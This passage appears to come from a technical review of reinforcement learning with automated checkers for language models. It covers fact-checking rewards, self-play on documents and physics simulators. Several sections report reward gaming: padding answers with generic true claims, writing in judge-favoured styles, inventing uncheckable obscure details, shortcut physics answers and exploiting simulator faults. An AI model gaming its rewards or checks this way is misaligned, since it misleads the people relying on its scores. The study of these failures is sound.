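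| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The precision reward didn't reduce the number of supported claims here, perhaps because of the added 1, but it made the answers less helpful. Adding the detail term produced the highest precision and the lowest win rate, because the model padded its answers with true but general statements. The relevance term reversed this and lowered precision by less than two points. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose the version with only the precision and relevance terms as their main model.

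The final evaluation used the original VeriScore, with different underlying models from the training checker's. This makes it less likely that the trained model had merely learned the training checker's quirks. But both versions work in the same way and could miss the same errors, and the study had no human raters because of the cost.

### An all-or-nothing reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, argue that partial credit encourages models to game the reward. Their reward is 1 if the judge, a 32-billion-parameter model, finds no contradiction between the answer and eight retrieved passages, and 0 otherwise. The judge reads the whole answer at once instead of splitting it into claims, which let them check answers two to four times as fast as with VeriScore. They also collected up to ten web pages for each question in advance and searched only those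 during training.

The Franklin biography would score 0 because of its Nobel Prize claim. Without that claim, it would score 1 even if it kept the baking lessons, because no page contradicts them. An answer of "I don't know" would also score 1.

Under this reward, adding a claim can never raise the score. If each claim has an independent 10% chance of contradicting a page, an answer with 5 claims passes 59% of the time and an answer with 20 claims passes 12% of the time. The best strategy would be to say nothing, but a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour prevents this. When Chen, Asai and colleagues made the penalty too weak, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers. They also stopped training if the score on any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, which partly explains why the model kept its other skills.

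They tested the method on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The long-answer figures below are the percentage of unsupported claims, averaged over biographies and the WildHallucinations benchmark. The short-answer figures are the percentage of wrong answers, averaged over PopQA (trivia) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

| Model and task | Untrained | VeriScore reward | All-or-nothing reward |
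|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, short answers | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, long answers | 66.2% | 46.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, short answers | 68.7% | 62.2% | 41.9% |

The 8-billion-parameter model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 53.9 with the all-or-nothing reward and to 42.2 with VeriScore. However, the VeriScore runs appear to have rewarded precision without a relevance term, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had found that such a term prevents this kind of decline. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against graded rewards in general.

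The model mostly learned what to leave out. Its biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the average number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. It declined to answer 55% of the trivia questions. When Chen, Asai and colleagues made it guess, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had learned almost no new facts.

### Both rewards on the same models

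*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained five Qwen3 and Llama models with each reward and tested them on five benchmarks. The gains were far smaller than in the original papers. The table shows average precision.

| Model | Untrained | VeriScore reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1% | 55.5% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% | 60.3% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.8% |
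| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4% | 54.4% | 54.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9% | 63.0% | 62.6% |

Neither reward is consistently better. The Llama models did include more correct claims. Llama-3.1-8B's coverage score rose from 67.7 to about 81 with either reward.

Luo and colleagues used these rewards as baselines for their own method, so they had less reason to tune them. They also used different training questions and a stronger judge, GPT-5. Their Llama-3.1-8B started at 63% precision, compared with 45% in the study by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. Their results suggest that the original gains depend heavily on the set-up, but don't show that those gains were false.

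In the paper's own method, VeriScore instead uses search evidence to label each step of the model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then removes anything from the final answer that depends on unreliable steps, and the model trains on the labelled reasoning and the edited answer. This raised Qwen3-8B's precision to 70.8% but lowered its coverage from 79.4 to 73.1. It probably worked better partly because a label on each step gives more information than one score for the whole answer. The editing by GPT-5, a much stronger model, may also have helped.

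### Training without live search

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) do all the searching before training begins. For each question, the original model writes eight answers. Another model extracts the claims, and a judge checks them against a copy of Wikipedia from July 2025. The most important supported claims become a checklist of about ten facts. The supported and contradicted claims also serve as training data for a "truthfulness model", which estimates whether a claim is true without looking anything up.

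During training, a small model marks each checklist item as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. Suppose an answer matches six of ten items, contradicts one and omits three. Its recall is 6/10 = 0.6, and its precision on the checklist is 6/7 ≈ 0.86. If the truthfulness model gives the answer's claims an average score of 0.8, the factual part of the reward under the best weights is:

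¼ × 0.6 + ¼ × 0.86 + ½ × 0.8 ≈ 0.76

Smaller terms cover readability, format and length.

With requests running in parallel, one check with this method took 2.0 seconds, compared with 10.6 for FActScore and 10.9 for VeriScore. It needed no searches, while FActScore needed 52 and VeriScore 33. Its judge models processed about 1,500 tokens (word fragments), compared with about 334,000 for VeriScore. Computing the rewards for a training step took 127 seconds, compared with 1,056 for FActScore. The preparation took 20 hours, but the faster reward computation would make up for that time after about 78 steps if the hardware is comparable.

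The reward combining the truthfulness model and the checklist also worked better than using live FActScore as the reward. It raised Qwen2.5-14B's FActScore from 46.8% to 61.2%, compared with 54.8% for training directly on FActScore. Using only the truthfulness model raised FActScore further, to 69.6%, but recall on the LongWiki benchmark fell from 0.66 to 0.37. With only the checklist, recall stayed high but precision on LongWiki fell slightly.

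The trade-off is that the method uses no information beyond the original model's answers and one old copy of Wikipedia. If a true fact appears in none of the eight answers, it can't be on the checklist, so its reward depends on the truthfulness model's guess. That model was right about 83% of the claims in a test set where half were true, which corresponds to a J of 0.67 (the share of true claims it accepts minus the share of false claims it accepts). Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method teaches no new facts and could reinforce the original model's mistakes.

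### Where the check goes wrong

Searches often don't find enough evidence to judge a claim. Li and colleagues' judge labelled about 693,000 claims from the 14-billion-parameter model as supported (80%), contradicted (4%) or having insufficient evidence (17%). For questions built from Wikipedia articles, the share with insufficient evidence was 32%.

The two main rewards treat these claims in opposite ways. VeriScore counts them as unsupported, so it penalises facts that few people have written about. The all-or-nothing reward lets them pass, so it penalises a falsehood only if a retrieved page contradicts it. Both errors are systematic because they depend on the topic. A model could exploit the second by inventing details too obscure for any page to contradict. This does not seem to have been the main effect in Chen, Asai and colleagues' experiments, since the share of unsupported claims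 also fell. But they had discarded every question with fewer than three web pages, where invented details would be least likely to be contradicted.

Sources can also be wrong. A search-based checker may always accept the false claim that Franklin took Photo 51, and ten pages that agree are little help if they were copied from one another. Davidson and colleagues note that retrieval increasingly relies on text written by language models. If a model's false claim ends up on a website, a later search may return that page as evidence, so that the claim is checked against the model's own earlier output. None of the training studies above measured how often this happens.

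The judge can misread even good sources. A careless judge might read a page about the 1962 Nobel Prize that praises Franklin's contribution and conclude that she won. In tests by Li and colleagues, the model that compares answers with checklists was right on 73 of 81 English cases and 129 of 147 Chinese ones. With an all-or-nothing reward, such errors do more harm to long answers. If a judge wrongly objected to 2% of correct claims, an answer with 30 correct claims would fail 45% of the time. But when Chen, Asai and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a finer rating from 0 to 10, the model learned to write in styles that the judge favoured.

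### When search adds something the model lacks

Search is only worth doing if the model can't check the claim itself. Davidson and colleagues tested whether flagship models from OpenAI and Google could do so, using share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, which differ in how much people write about them. As with the invented facts, recognition came before recall. The models could neither recognize nor recall the least-covered facts, could only recognize those in a middle range, and could do both for the best-covered facts.

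In the middle range, a model can do some of the checking without search. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of false ones, for a J of 0.68, close to that of Li and colleagues' truthfulness model. But Davidson and colleagues supplied the false scores, and a model would probably reject fewer of its own mistakes. A second model is only a partly independent check. On share prices, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each right more than 90% of the time, but they failed on the same questions more than twice as often as expected by chance.

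When Davidson and colleagues continued training smaller models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to recall facts they had already learned collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly. So a model may still be able to check a fact it can no longer produce. Recognition is less useful for facts that change over time. When checking which song held a given chart position in a given week, the large models were more likely to accept a wrong song if it had held that position a week earlier or later.

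Search therefore adds most when a reliable record exists but few texts repeat it, or when the answer has changed. The models never reliably learned lottery numbers for any year, but a search can find them in a published table in seconds. Luo and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Giving Qwen3-8B search results while it wrote its answers raised its combined score for precision and coverage from 39.9 to 84.4 on biographies, but only from 71.2 to 73.2 on FAVA, a set of more general questions. Some of the gain on biographies may come from the scoring method, which also uses search and may find the same pages.

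Training a model on a search-based score doesn't show it the facts in the search results, as reading them while answering would. A low score can discourage the claim that Franklin won the Nobel Prize, but it doesn't supply the names of the people who did. This explains why the trained models got better at selecting what they already knew without learning much else. Teaching them new facts would require training on the documents themselves, or on questions drawn from those documents.

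Search is least useful for checking claims that nobody has written about, such as a new experimental result, because it returns nothing for either a real discovery or a plausible fabrication. A model whose self-written tasks go beyond published knowledge would need another source of evidence to tell the two apart.

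## Questions and answer keys drawn from documents

Fact-checking by search starts from a claim and looks for evidence. A model can also start from a passage in a document, pick out a fact and write a question that has this fact as its answer. Because the answer key exists before anyone attempts the question, a simple program can check attempts against it with very little computation.

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), developed at Meta, builds a self-generated curriculum on this idea. The name stands for Self-Play In Corpus Environments, where a corpus is a collection of documents.

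### Hiding the document from the solver

One model plays both proposer and solver, but only the proposer sees the document. Liu and colleagues call this information asymmetry. If neither role had the document, the proposer's answer key would be no more reliable than the solver's answers. If both had it, the solver could often just copy the answer. Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks a passage of up to about 6,000 tokens.
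2. The proposer writes either a multiple-choice question with four options or a question with a short free answer. The question must make sense without the passage.
3. The solver answers the question eight times from memory and reasoning alone.
4. A program gives each answer 1 if it matches the key and 0 if it doesn't.
5. Training updates the shared weights, using these scores for the solver and a separate reward for the proposer.

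The proposer's reward depends on p, the share of the solver's answers that match the key:

reward = exp(−(V − 0.25)² / 0.02), where V = p(1 − p)

V is the variance of the solver's scores. At a pass rate of 50%, V is 0.25 and the reward is exp(0) = 1. At 10% or 90%, V is 0.09 and the reward is exp(−1.28) ≈ 0.28. The proposer loses 0.1 for a badly formatted question. R-Zero's reward also peaks at 50%, but it measures agreement with a majority vote, whereas SPICE uses an answer key that the solver did not help write.

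One document in the paper gives the diameters of the Sun (1,391,000 km) and the Moon (3,475 km) and the distance from Earth to the Sun (149,600,000 km). After 50 training steps, the proposer used it to ask for the diameter of the Moon. After 480 steps, it asked about an alien planet with perfect solar eclipses. The planet's moon is as wide as ours and orbits at 374,000 km, its star is as wide as the Sun, and the solver has to find the distance to the star. In a perfect eclipse the moon and the star appear equally large, so:

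distance = 374,000 × 1,391,000 / 3,475 ≈ 149,700,000 km

The closest option is 149,600,000 km, which is also the answer in the key. An early version of the solver guessed that stars are about 1,000 times as far away as moons and chose 374,000,000 km. A later version used the ratio and chose correctly, despite a small error in the final division.

The document gives 149,600,000 km as the distance to our own Sun, but it doesn't confirm that this number answers the question about the alien planet. That depends on whether the proposer set up the problem correctly. If the proposer had written 187,000 km for the moon's orbit, the right answer would have been about 74,900,000 km, close to another option, but the answer key could still have been 149,600,000 km. As the questions get harder, the key depends less on the document and more on the model's own reasoning.

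### Results and the role of the documents

Liu and colleagues trained four base models (models that have only learned to predict text) for 640 iterations on 20,000 documents, half mathematical and half general. They compared SPICE with R-Zero, which uses no outside information, and Absolute Zero, which checks answers by running code. They also tried a fixed proposer, a 32-billion-parameter model that read the same documents but didn't learn during training. The table shows average accuracy on 11 benchmarks.

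| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | OctoThinker-3B | OctoThinker-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 43.0% | 14.7% | 20.5% |
| R-Zero | 39.5% | 46.3% | 20.3% | 29.9% |
| Absolute Zero | 40.7% | 46.5% | 21.7% | 29.4% |
| Fixed stronger proposer | 43.0% | 45.6% | 21.0% | 28.2% |
| SPICE | 44.9% | 48.7% | 25.2% | 32.4% |

The fixed proposer did worse than R-Zero on both 8-billion-parameter models, even though it was larger and had documents. The proposer therefore needs to adapt to the solver as well as have documents. SPICE's proposer did adapt, since the pass rate of one frozen solver fell from 55% to 35% when Liu and colleagues tested it against successive versions of the proposer.

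In the detailed results, SPICE's score matches that of the untrained model or another method to the decimal in 20 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark. Some ties are normal on small tests, but this many are hard to explain by chance. In a separate comparison of proposer rewards, SPICE with Absolute Zero's reward has the same scores as Absolute Zero itself on all 11 benchmarks. These matches may be copying errors, but they make it more important to repeat the experiments independently.

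Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with and without documents to isolate the documents' effect. Its score rose from 35.8% to 43.9% with documents and to 40.7% without them, so training without documents produced 4.9 of the 8.1 points gained, or about 60%. In the main results, SPICE scores 44.9% on the same model, which would lower that share to 54%. The one-point difference between the two SPICE figures also makes the 3.2-point benefit from documents uncertain.

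Much of the gain that doesn't depend on documents probably comes from learning to give answers in the expected form. With SPICE, OctoThinker-3B's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, rose from 3.5% to 26.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the untrained model must usually have failed to give a usable answer, and the trained model scored little better than guessing. This benchmark accounts for about 2 points of the model's average gain of 10.5 points.

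The documents seem to affect what the model learns. Qwen3-4B averaged 53.4% in mathematics and 29.8% in general reasoning with only mathematical documents, compared with 44.4% and 37.0% with only general documents. The subject of the documents should have mattered less if they served only as prompts for practice.

### Repetitions and successors

Liu and colleagues had not released their code, so Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WIST*, rebuilt SPICE from its published description. They trained for 50 steps instead of 640 and used only mathematical documents. SPICE beat R-Zero by 0.5 to 2.7 points across five models. Qwen3-4B, for example, rose from 33.3% to 40.6% with R-Zero and to 41.8% with SPICE. In the original study, SPICE's lead was 2.4 to 5.4 points, and the shorter training may explain part of the difference.

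Documents helped more in medicine, at least for larger models. When Li and colleagues switched to medical papers, Qwen3-8B's average on three medical benchmarks rose from 40.2% to 45.1% with R-Zero and to 53.1% with SPICE, but for Qwen3-4B the two methods were half a point apart.

*CasePlay* (2026) found a much smaller benefit. A short round of supervised training first raised Qwen3-8B's average on seven medical and science benchmarks from 41.0% to 63.1%. Training with SPICE on 4,281 reports of individual patients then raised it to just 63.7%, while R-Zero lowered it to 62.4%. Both studies used MedQA and Medbullets. On MedQA, Li and colleagues' SPICE model reached 58.9%, while supervised training alone reached 83.6% in CasePlay. Much of the large medical gain in WIST may therefore be easier for a model to learn in other ways. SPICE did add more to CasePlay's smaller models, at 2.8 and 1.7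 points.

WIST and CasePlay both present methods that compete with SPICE, so the researchers had less reason to tune it. But CasePlay also examined why SPICE gained so little. SPICE's questions covered only about a third of the text in the reports, because the proposer kept generating questions about the most prominent facts. Many questions at the ideal difficulty were also poor. Of those with a pass rate of exactly 50%, 31.3% scored 0.6 or less out of 1 for quality. Training on a random selection of questions with a 50% pass rate raised the average to 63.5%, while training on only the better ones raised it to 64.3%.

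CasePlay's own method therefore assigns a different fact from the report to each attempt at writing a question, and adds a quality score to the proposer's reward. It reached 66.2%. However, the quality score comes from the solver, so the method again relies on self-judgment. The solver's scores correlated at 0.705 with those of DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, but both models could miss some of the same flaws.

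WIST replaces the fixed collection with the open web. The model divides a subject into ever narrower topics, searches for pages on each and concentrates on topics where its pass rate is close to 50%. WIST beat SPICE by 0.7 to 1.3 points on four of the five models but scored 0.7 points lower on the smallest. Li and colleagues attribute the lower score partly to noisy web pages.

### When the answer key is wrong

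Liu and colleagues claim that SPICE "breaks the verification bottleneck" that had confined self-play to fields such as mathematics and code. Whether it does depends partly on how reliable the answer keys are. Zhu and Kang distinguish two sources of error, a wrong key and a faulty comparison with the key. Matching short answers mostly avoids faulty comparisons, but the key can still be wrong if the document is wrong, the proposer misread it, or the question doesn't fit the answer.

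A wrong answer key often does no direct harm to the solver. If none of the solver's answers match it, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar effect in majority voting. In one study, only 37% of the majority labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct because wrong answers rarely matched a wrong label.

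This protection is weaker for multiple-choice questions. A solver that guesses at random among four options will match a wrong key about a quarter of the time. Training then strengthens the wrong answer, and a pass rate of 25% gives the proposer a reward of 0.82. The protection also fails when the proposer's mistake comes from false information in its weights, because the solver has the same weights and will probably make the same mistake.

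*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested errors of this last kind by replacing correct keys with the model's own most common wrong answer. Up to 30% wrong keys made little difference in most settings. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% in mathematics and science, but a Llama model got worse at 50%. SPICE could therefore probably cope with a moderate error rate, but its rate may rise during training. R-Zero's labels became less accurate as its questions got harder, and SPICE also pushes its proposer toward harder questions. The frozen solver's falling pass rate could partly reflect wrong keys, since a program that only compares answers can't distinguish a hard question from one with a wrong key.

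### Answers too long to match

Matching also limits what the model can practise. In SPICE, the proposer's instructions limit text answers to one to three words, such as "Newton" or "gradient descent". Matching can check the name of a disease taken from a case report, but it can't grade a treatment plan, a legal argument or a research proposal, because good answers can differ in almost every word. SPICE's benchmarks all have short answers too, so its results don't show whether the training helps with longer work.

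Later methods allow freer answers by using a model as judge again. In *SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the solver does see the documents and learns to find and combine information in long texts. An answer passes if it contains the key word for word, or if the same model judges it equivalent to the key in most of eight verdicts. The second test lets correct paraphrases pass. But a wrong answer also passes if either test mistakenly accepts it, and the first test could accept a list of guesses that includes the key.

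SCOPE, described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), sets open-ended tasks based on documents. A frozen copy of the original model writes grading criteria for each task and marks the answers. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or tone could mislead them. Giving the open model GPT-OSS-120B criteria raised its accuracy from 50% to 84%. It still judged about one in six comparisons wrongly, and a model can learn to exploit the features that lead to these errors. In such methods, the document makes the task more realistic, but the score again depends on a model's judgment.

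### The ceiling of a corpus

A document can only supply an answer key for things that its author knew or that follow from what the author wrote. Questions from documents can still teach a model some of the many things it failed to absorb from its training data. When answers are free-form, training can only strengthen a response that the solver already gives occasionally, but multiple choice lets the solver guess a right answer it would not have produced itself and then learn it.

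Combining documents can produce questions whose answers no single document states. *SPARK* (2026) extracts facts from many scientific papers, links them in a network and writes questions that follow a chain of links. It reports better results than self-play on plain documents, with a larger advantage for longer chains. However, each added link is another place where an extraction error can make the answer key wrong.

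Neither approach can settle a question whose answer isn't implied by existing text, such as whether an untested drug works. Writing new questions about the same documents doesn't add evidence, although Liu and colleagues call their corpus a "near-inexhaustible" source of questions. Newly published documents do add evidence, but someone else has to do the research first.

*SPADE* (2026) uses documents only as a source of ideas. The proposer turns a passage into a small program that presents the solver with a situation, responds to the solver's actions and determines the score. The answer therefore doesn't have to appear in any text, but the program has to represent the situation correctly.

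## Physics simulators as checkers

A physics engine is a program that takes a description of some objects and calculates how they will move. It can settle some questions that no document answers. For example, if a model designs a new catapult, a physics engine can estimate its range.

A physics engine simulates motion in small time steps. At each step it computes the forces on every object, uses them to update the object's velocity, and uses the new velocity to update its position. This makes the output approximate. Without air resistance, a dropped ball falls 4.9 metres in its first second. An engine with steps of a tenth of a second gets 5.39 metres, and one with steps of a hundredth of a second gets 4.95.

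Smaller steps reduce this numerical error but take more computing. They don't reduce the error from the equations themselves. Many engines, for example, ignore air resistance, treat solid objects as perfectly rigid and use simple formulas for friction.

Developers combine physics engines with language models in three ways. A simulation can supply the answers to generated questions, score a design or program that a model proposes, or serve as a tool while the model reasons. In this last use, the simulation informs the model's answer but doesn't score it. Mind's Eye (2022), an early example of such a tool, ran a simulation and gave the model the result before the model answered a physics question.

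When a language model uses a simulator as a tool, the raw output is a very long list of positions and velocities, which language models read badly. Memery and Subr (2026), in *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, translate this output into labelled events, such as a ball rolling over an obstacle. A language model writes small programs that detect these events, and a search keeps the programs that give similar labels to similar simulations. These detectors also bring the simulator closer to a checker, because a model can use them to turn a goal in plain language into a program that scores any simulation by how well it meets the goal.

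### Generating questions with Sim2Reason

Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, use simulation to produce mechanics questions with known answers. Their system, Sim2Reason, isn't a self-generated curriculum, because a fixed program writes the tasks. It works in four steps:

1. The program builds a random scene in a small description language. The basic parts are bodies, such as blocks, pulleys and springs. Bodies combine into entities, such as a block hanging from a fixed pulley, and each entity has set points where it can connect to others. This rules out impossible scenes. The language also varies only properties that affect the motion, such as a block's mass.
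2. MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, simulates the scene and records velocities, forces, energies and string tensions. If a block hits a pulley or falls off a slope, its acceleration jumps. The program looks for such jumps and discards the rest of the recording.
3. The program picks a body, a quantity and a moment, and fills in a question template.
4. A filter removes questions that a model could answer correctly with the wrong physics.

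There are three types of question. A numeric question asks for a value, such as the velocity of block A after 3 seconds. A reverse question gives that velocity and asks for a hidden property of the scene, such as the block's mass. A symbolic question replaces the numbers with letters and asks for a formula. The main training runs used only numeric questions.

An answer earns the reward if it is within 5% of the simulator's value. Without this tolerance, the checker would reject correct reasoning whenever the simulator's own small errors changed the result. But the tolerance also lets through wrong answers that happen to be close. This problem was severe in Egashira and colleagues' experiments with sums, where their checker for near misses soon accepted almost everything.

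### A shortcut that earns the reward

Faulty physics can also produce a nearly correct answer. Prabhudesai and colleagues illustrate this with a block on a movable wedge. Suppose a 4 kg wedge stands on a frictionless floor, with a 1 kg block on its frictionless slope. The slope rises 3 metres for every 4 metres along the floor, so the sine of its angle is 0.6 and the cosine is 0.8. A horizontal force F pushes on the tall end of the wedge, and the problem is to find the wedge's acceleration, a. Gravity is rounded to 10 m/s².

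A careless solver treats the block and wedge as a single 5 kg object, which gives a = F/5. But the block can slide. The two objects push on each other with a force N at right angles to the slope, which gives two equations:

wedge, horizontally: F − 0.6N = 4a

block, at right angles to the slope: N − 8 = 0.6a

Substituting N = 8 + 0.6a into the first equation gives a = (F − 4.8)/4.36. The table compares this with the shortcut.

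| Force | Correct acceleration | Shortcut | Does the shortcut earn the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 N | 3.49 m/s² | 4.00 m/s² | No, 15% too high |
| 37.5 N | 7.50 m/s² | 7.50 m/s² | Yes, exact |
| 40 N | 8.07 m/s² | 8.00 m/s² | Yes, 1% too low |

At 37.5 N the block happens to stay still on the slope, so the shortcut gives the right answer. Rewarding the shortcut would teach the model to assume that the block and wedge always move together, which is false at 20 N.

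Sim2Reason's filter simulates simplified versions of each scene, with an entity removed or a joint glued. If any of these gives the same answer as the full scene, the filter discards the question. About 15% of questions fail this test. In the example, gluing the block to the wedge doesn't change the answer at 37.5 N, so the filter would discard that question but keep the one at 20 N. It would also keep the 40 N question unless it counted answers within 5% of each other as the same. The filter catches only the kinds of simplification its designers thought of.

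### Gains on Physics Olympiad problems

Prabhudesai and colleagues trained five Qwen models and tested them on 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Most runs used about 6,400 simulated questions. The last column shows each gain as a number of problems.

| Model | Before | After | Extra problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7% | 13.2% | about 6 |
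| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% | 15.1% | about 3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.1% | 20.5% | about 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.8% | 25.2% | about 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 35.6% | 40.0% | about 3 |

The paper's abstract gives the gain as 5 to 10 percentage points, but the gains in these results range from 4.3 to 7.5. On 77 problems, five points is about four problems. For a model that solves a fifth of the problems, the standard error of a single score is about 4.6 points, roughly the size of most of the gains. The comparison is more precise than this suggests because each model was tested on the same problems before and after training, but no single model's gain is strong evidence. The improvement across all five models is more persuasive, although they share a test and come from one family.

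Larger tests support the result. On 512 mechanics problems from an Indian textbook, the five models gained between 1.8 and 7.6 points. The 32-billion-parameter model's score also rose from 34.4% to 52.3% on mechanics questions from JEEBench, which draws on an Indian university entrance exam. Many of those questions resemble the simulated scenes.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from learning physics. The same 32-billion-parameter model improved by 4.4 points on a general mathematics benchmark, so some of the gain probably came from better calculation. When Prabhudesai and colleagues trained the smallest model on 17,000 mathematics problems instead, its Olympiad score rose to 10.0%, an increase more than half as large as the one from simulated physics. Qwen models can also improve when trained with random rewards.

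Two other runs with the smallest model suggest that the content of the questions mattered and that practice with simulated scenes wasn't enough by itself. Training on reverse questions left the model's score almost unchanged at 5.8%, and training on numeric questions without the shortcut filter raised it to only 7.1%. But the gap between 7.1% and 13.2% is only about five problems, from one small model.

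Olympiad problems make many of the same idealisations as the simulator, such as frictionless slopes and weightless strings. The improvement that Prabhudesai and colleagues call "sim-to-real transfer" is therefore evidence that simulation can teach textbook mechanics, but not that the model can predict how a real machine will behave.

### When the model writes the simulation

Before building Sim2Reason, Prabhudesai and colleagues tried having models write simulator code to solve physics problems. This failed because the code often didn't run or didn't represent the problem correctly.

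They later tested three exam problems that their scene language couldn't yet express. An AI agent that wrote scenes directly in MuJoCo's own format succeeded on one. On the other two, it misplaced objects, set up joints wrongly or left parts out. When the agent instead added new entities to the scene language, it succeeded on all three, with minor corrections. Three problems are too few to establish a success rate, but they suggest that a restricted language helps.

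This matters for self-generated curricula, where the model would have to describe the scenes itself. A simulator computes an answer for whatever scene it receives, whether or not that scene matches the question. SPICE had a similar weakness, because its documents gave no way to check whether the proposer had set up a problem correctly. A scene language prevents some of these mistakes but limits the tasks to combinations of the parts it contains.

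### Scoring designs and programs

A simulator can also score work that has no answer key. *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (2025) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model to design machines for the video game Besiege. Invalid machines score 0. Valid vehicles are scored on how far they travel in the right direction, and valid throwing machines are scored on how far and how high the boulder goes. The throwing task needed extra constraints because a machine could otherwise score well by carrying or rolling the boulder.

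In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues, 2026), the model writes the simulation program itself. Its task is to solve partial differential equations, which describe how a quantity such as temperature or water depth varies across space and often over time. The method, RLVP, runs each program on hidden test cases and computes:

reward = V × exp(−E/0.05) × exp(−D/2)

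V is 1 if the program runs and returns finite numbers in the right format, and 0 otherwise. E is the relative error compared with a hidden reference solution. D compares how closely the program's output and the reference satisfy the equation. If a program has E = 0.01 and D = 0.2, its reward is 0.82 × 0.90 ≈ 0.74. If E rises to 0.2, the reward falls below 0.02. Two programs that both run can get very different rewards, whereas a pass/fail test of whether they run would score them the same.

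The reference solutions are usually approximate too, because few of these equations can be solved exactly. Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues faced the same problem with the 71 example solvers they collected to prepare the models. To check some of them, they chose a solution, calculated the extra term the equation needed for that solution to be exact, and tested whether the solver recovered it. For one equation, halving the grid spacing cut the error to a quarter, as theory predicts. They also compared some solvers with published results.

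The models first learned from the example solvers, then trained with the reward on eight types of equation. A program counted as successful if its error was at most 1%. On new cases of the same equations, a single program from the 3-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter models succeeded 63%, 68% and 89% of the time. The original models succeeded at most 6% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 24%, though it hadn't received the same preparation.

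Much of this success didn't require a physics score. When the reward for the 7-billion-parameter model checked only whether the program ran properly, 58% of its programs succeeded. Adding the accuracy term to the reward raised this to 71%.

Results were much weaker on ten equations the models hadn't trained on. The table shows success rates after the models learned from the examples ("before") and after further training with the RLVP reward ("after").

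| Model | One program, before | One program, after | At least one of eight, before | At least one of eight, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 3% | 7% | 15% | 20% |
| 7B | 4% | 11% | 28% | 57% |
| 14B | 14% | 21% | 60% | 50% |

Nearly half of the largest model's 21% comes from one equation, Gray–Scott, on which every program succeeded. Gray–Scott describes two reacting chemicals that spread through space, and it is much like an equation in the training set. After RLVP, no model solved any case of three of the ten equations, although some of the original models had solved cases of two of those three.

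The fall from 60% to 50% may mean that training made the largest model's programs less varied, as Song and colleagues found with self-approved answers. But each model wrote only eight programs per equation, and one lucky program can change an equation's score from 0% to 100%. The evidence supports some transfer to related equations, but not a general ability to write solvers.

### Exploiting faults in the simulator

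A simulator's faults are systematic, so training or search can find and use them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, separates flawed rewards from exploits that break the intended limits of the environment. More accurate physics in the simulator can fix only the second kind of problem.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents for the physical world, gives two examples of flawed rewards. In the RoboGen system, a reward meant to make a robot fold a chair encouraged it to unfold the chair. In another system, AnyTask, a search for rewards produced a robot that pushed objects when it should have picked them up. Both errors could occur even with perfect simulated physics. Flawed rewards are a particular risk when a language model writes both the task and the reward code.

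In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) document faults in the simulation itself. They wanted three-dimensional arrangements of solar panels that would collect more sunlight over a day than flat ones. A language model repeatedly rewrote a program that generated the shape, and a simulator traced the sun's rays to calculate the energy each shape would collect. The process didn't change the model's weights, but it selected for high scores, as training does.

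The first winning designs seemed to be about four times as efficient as a flat panel. Some of their panels floated unsupported, which let light pass underneath, and the simulator had no rule against this. To fix it, a coding agent proposed a check that starts from the panels touching the ground and follows shared corners from one panel to the next. If the check can't reach every panel, the design loses most of its score.

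The search then exposed another fault by producing stacks of overlapping panels and slivers less than a millimetre wide. The ray-tracing program missed the boundaries between them, so several panels could collect the same light without casting shadows on one another. The simulator's code was based on a 2012 study, and the fault had probably caused little trouble because nobody had given the simulator such designs before.

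To handle this, Brenner and colleagues ran the search, had the coding agent and a human expert check the winning designs for violations of physics, changed the simulator or the score, and repeated the cycle. In the corrected simulator, the best design with the same panel area as the 2012 study's open cube collected 2.9% more energy than the cube.

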